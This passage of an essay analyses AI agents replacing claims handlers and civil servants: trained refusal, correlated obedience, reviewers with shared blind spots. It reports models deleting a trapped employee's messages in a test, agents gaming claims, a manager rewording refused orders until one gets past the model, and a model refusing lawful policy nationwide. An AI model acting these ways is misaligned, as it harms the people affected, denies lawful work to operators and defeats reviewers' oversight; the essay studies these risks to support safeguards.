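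A score therefore helps reviewers decide whose work to examine first, but a high score is a poor reason to stop examining someone's work. Some users of Team Agent wanted to give AI agents more freedom as they build up a good record, and the same caution applies there. If an agent is allowed to approve £50,000 claims because it handled 500 claims of £50 correctly, its record may be no evidence of how it handles large sums. Organisations should assess an agent separately for each kind of task before giving it more freedom, and reviewers should keep sampling its work afterwards.

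### Training a model to refuse

Owners, liability and appeals mostly take effect after someone has been harmed, whereas a refusal can prevent the harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models, gives a political reason for training models to refuse. People who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and employees. Replacing those soldiers, officials and employees with AI could remove a check on abuse. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" and refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if Anthropic asks.

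Under the constitution, Claude should also object openly, without deceiving or sabotaging the people it works for, and for now should more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. There are good reasons for this restriction, since a model may have misunderstood the situation or believed a planted document. But it means that only the manager who gave an order may know that Claude refused it, whereas a claims handler who refuses can also tell a regulator.

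A published intention doesn't show how a model will behave, and the workplace tests described earlier found wide differences between models. The two Claude models that never deleted the trapped employee's messages in Rivasseau's test came out before the constitution, so their behaviour can't show whether the constitution works.

Trained refusal would still have an advantage over the warnings that Köbis and co-authors added to prompts, which often had to name the exact form of cheating. A model trained not to deceive people in general might refuse a kind of fraud that nobody at the insurer had thought to prohibit.

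### One model in many jobs

Such a model can be much more scrupulous than the people it replaces and still be a weaker barrier to a dishonest scheme. Suppose a scheme needs ten claims handlers, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Now suppose the insurer uses one model for all ten jobs. There is only a 20% chance that the model would obey the order, but if it obeys in one job it obeys in all ten, so the chance of complete obedience is also 20%, nearly twice as high as with the human handlers.

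The result depends on whether the scheme needs everyone to comply. If each obedient handler does a separate piece of harm, the people do four times as much harm on average, but if one refusal would stop the whole scheme, the people are safer. Real colleagues influence one another, which makes the difference smaller.

The manager can also reword a refused order and try again. If each new wording has a 5% chance of getting past the model, and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give him a 64% chance of success, and he can then use the successful wording for every claim. If he asked twenty human handlers instead, twenty people would know about the order and could report him. The insurer can restore some of this risk by sending a record of every refused order to someone outside the manager's department.

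Schmitz and Bryson make a similar point about civil servants. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that public services stay stable partly because officials' different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some officials question instructions or blow the whistle when others would not. Widespread use of AI systems with the same disposition could reduce that variety and weaken a government's ability to resist extreme policies, including lawful ones. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the finding that most of Rivasseau's models behaved the same way in every run.

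Using models from several developers would help, although the models may have learned from much of the same text. Keeping some people in the process adds variety more reliably.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Shared dispositions also weaken AI review. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20 out of 100 gamed claims. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 4 of the claims. But if 15 of the claims use a trick that neither can recognise, at least those 15 will get through, and adding eight more reviewers of the same kind will not catch them.

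This could happen when the reviewer learned from examples similar to those that trained the agent that did the work, or when it is a copy of that agent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, checked its own alignment research for cheating. Such reviewers can still be useful, as the AI critics of the rejected conference papers were.

An insurer can test whether two AI reviewers miss the same faults by giving both the same claims with known faults planted in them. If each misses 12 of 60 faulty claims, they would both miss about two or three of the same ones by chance. If they miss nine of the same claims, the second reviewer adds much less than its own score suggests. The insurer should also have a person read a random sample of the claims that every AI reviewer approved, because disagreements between reviewers can't reveal a fault that they all miss. Giving the second reviewer different information,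 such as the original photographs instead of the first agent's summary, may help more than giving it a different name and prompt.

### Whose values?

A model that refuses instructions acts on values its developer chose. One company could then decide what thousands of insurers, hospitals and government offices may do, though no one elected it. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI systems may also favour the interests of the companies that provide them. Anthropic's statement that Claude should refuse even Anthropic is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic trains Claude and can change that statement.

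The objection is particularly serious in government. Schmitz and Bryson recall the sociologist Max Weber's ideal of a civil servant who carries out a legitimate order as if he agreed with it, because elected leaders, not officials, should make policy. Suppose a new government lawfully tightens the rules for a benefit, and the model used in every benefits office declines to apply them. A single official who did this would affect a few hundred cases, which her colleagues would probably handle, but the model could stop the policy nationwide.

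People's refusals also reflect values that nobody voted for, but those values differ from person to person, so usually no single outlook prevails. The comparison suggests keeping a model's refusals narrow. Few people would object if it refused to hide a violent crime, forge evidence or help someone seize power. If an instruction is disputed but lawful, the model should state its concern and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Developers should publish what they train models to refuse, so that operators and the public can object.

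Refusal should also create little extra work when the model is wrong. If the model mistakenly refuses to process 1% of the insurer's claims and passes them to a reviewer, she has 100 extra files a month, which take her 20 hours.
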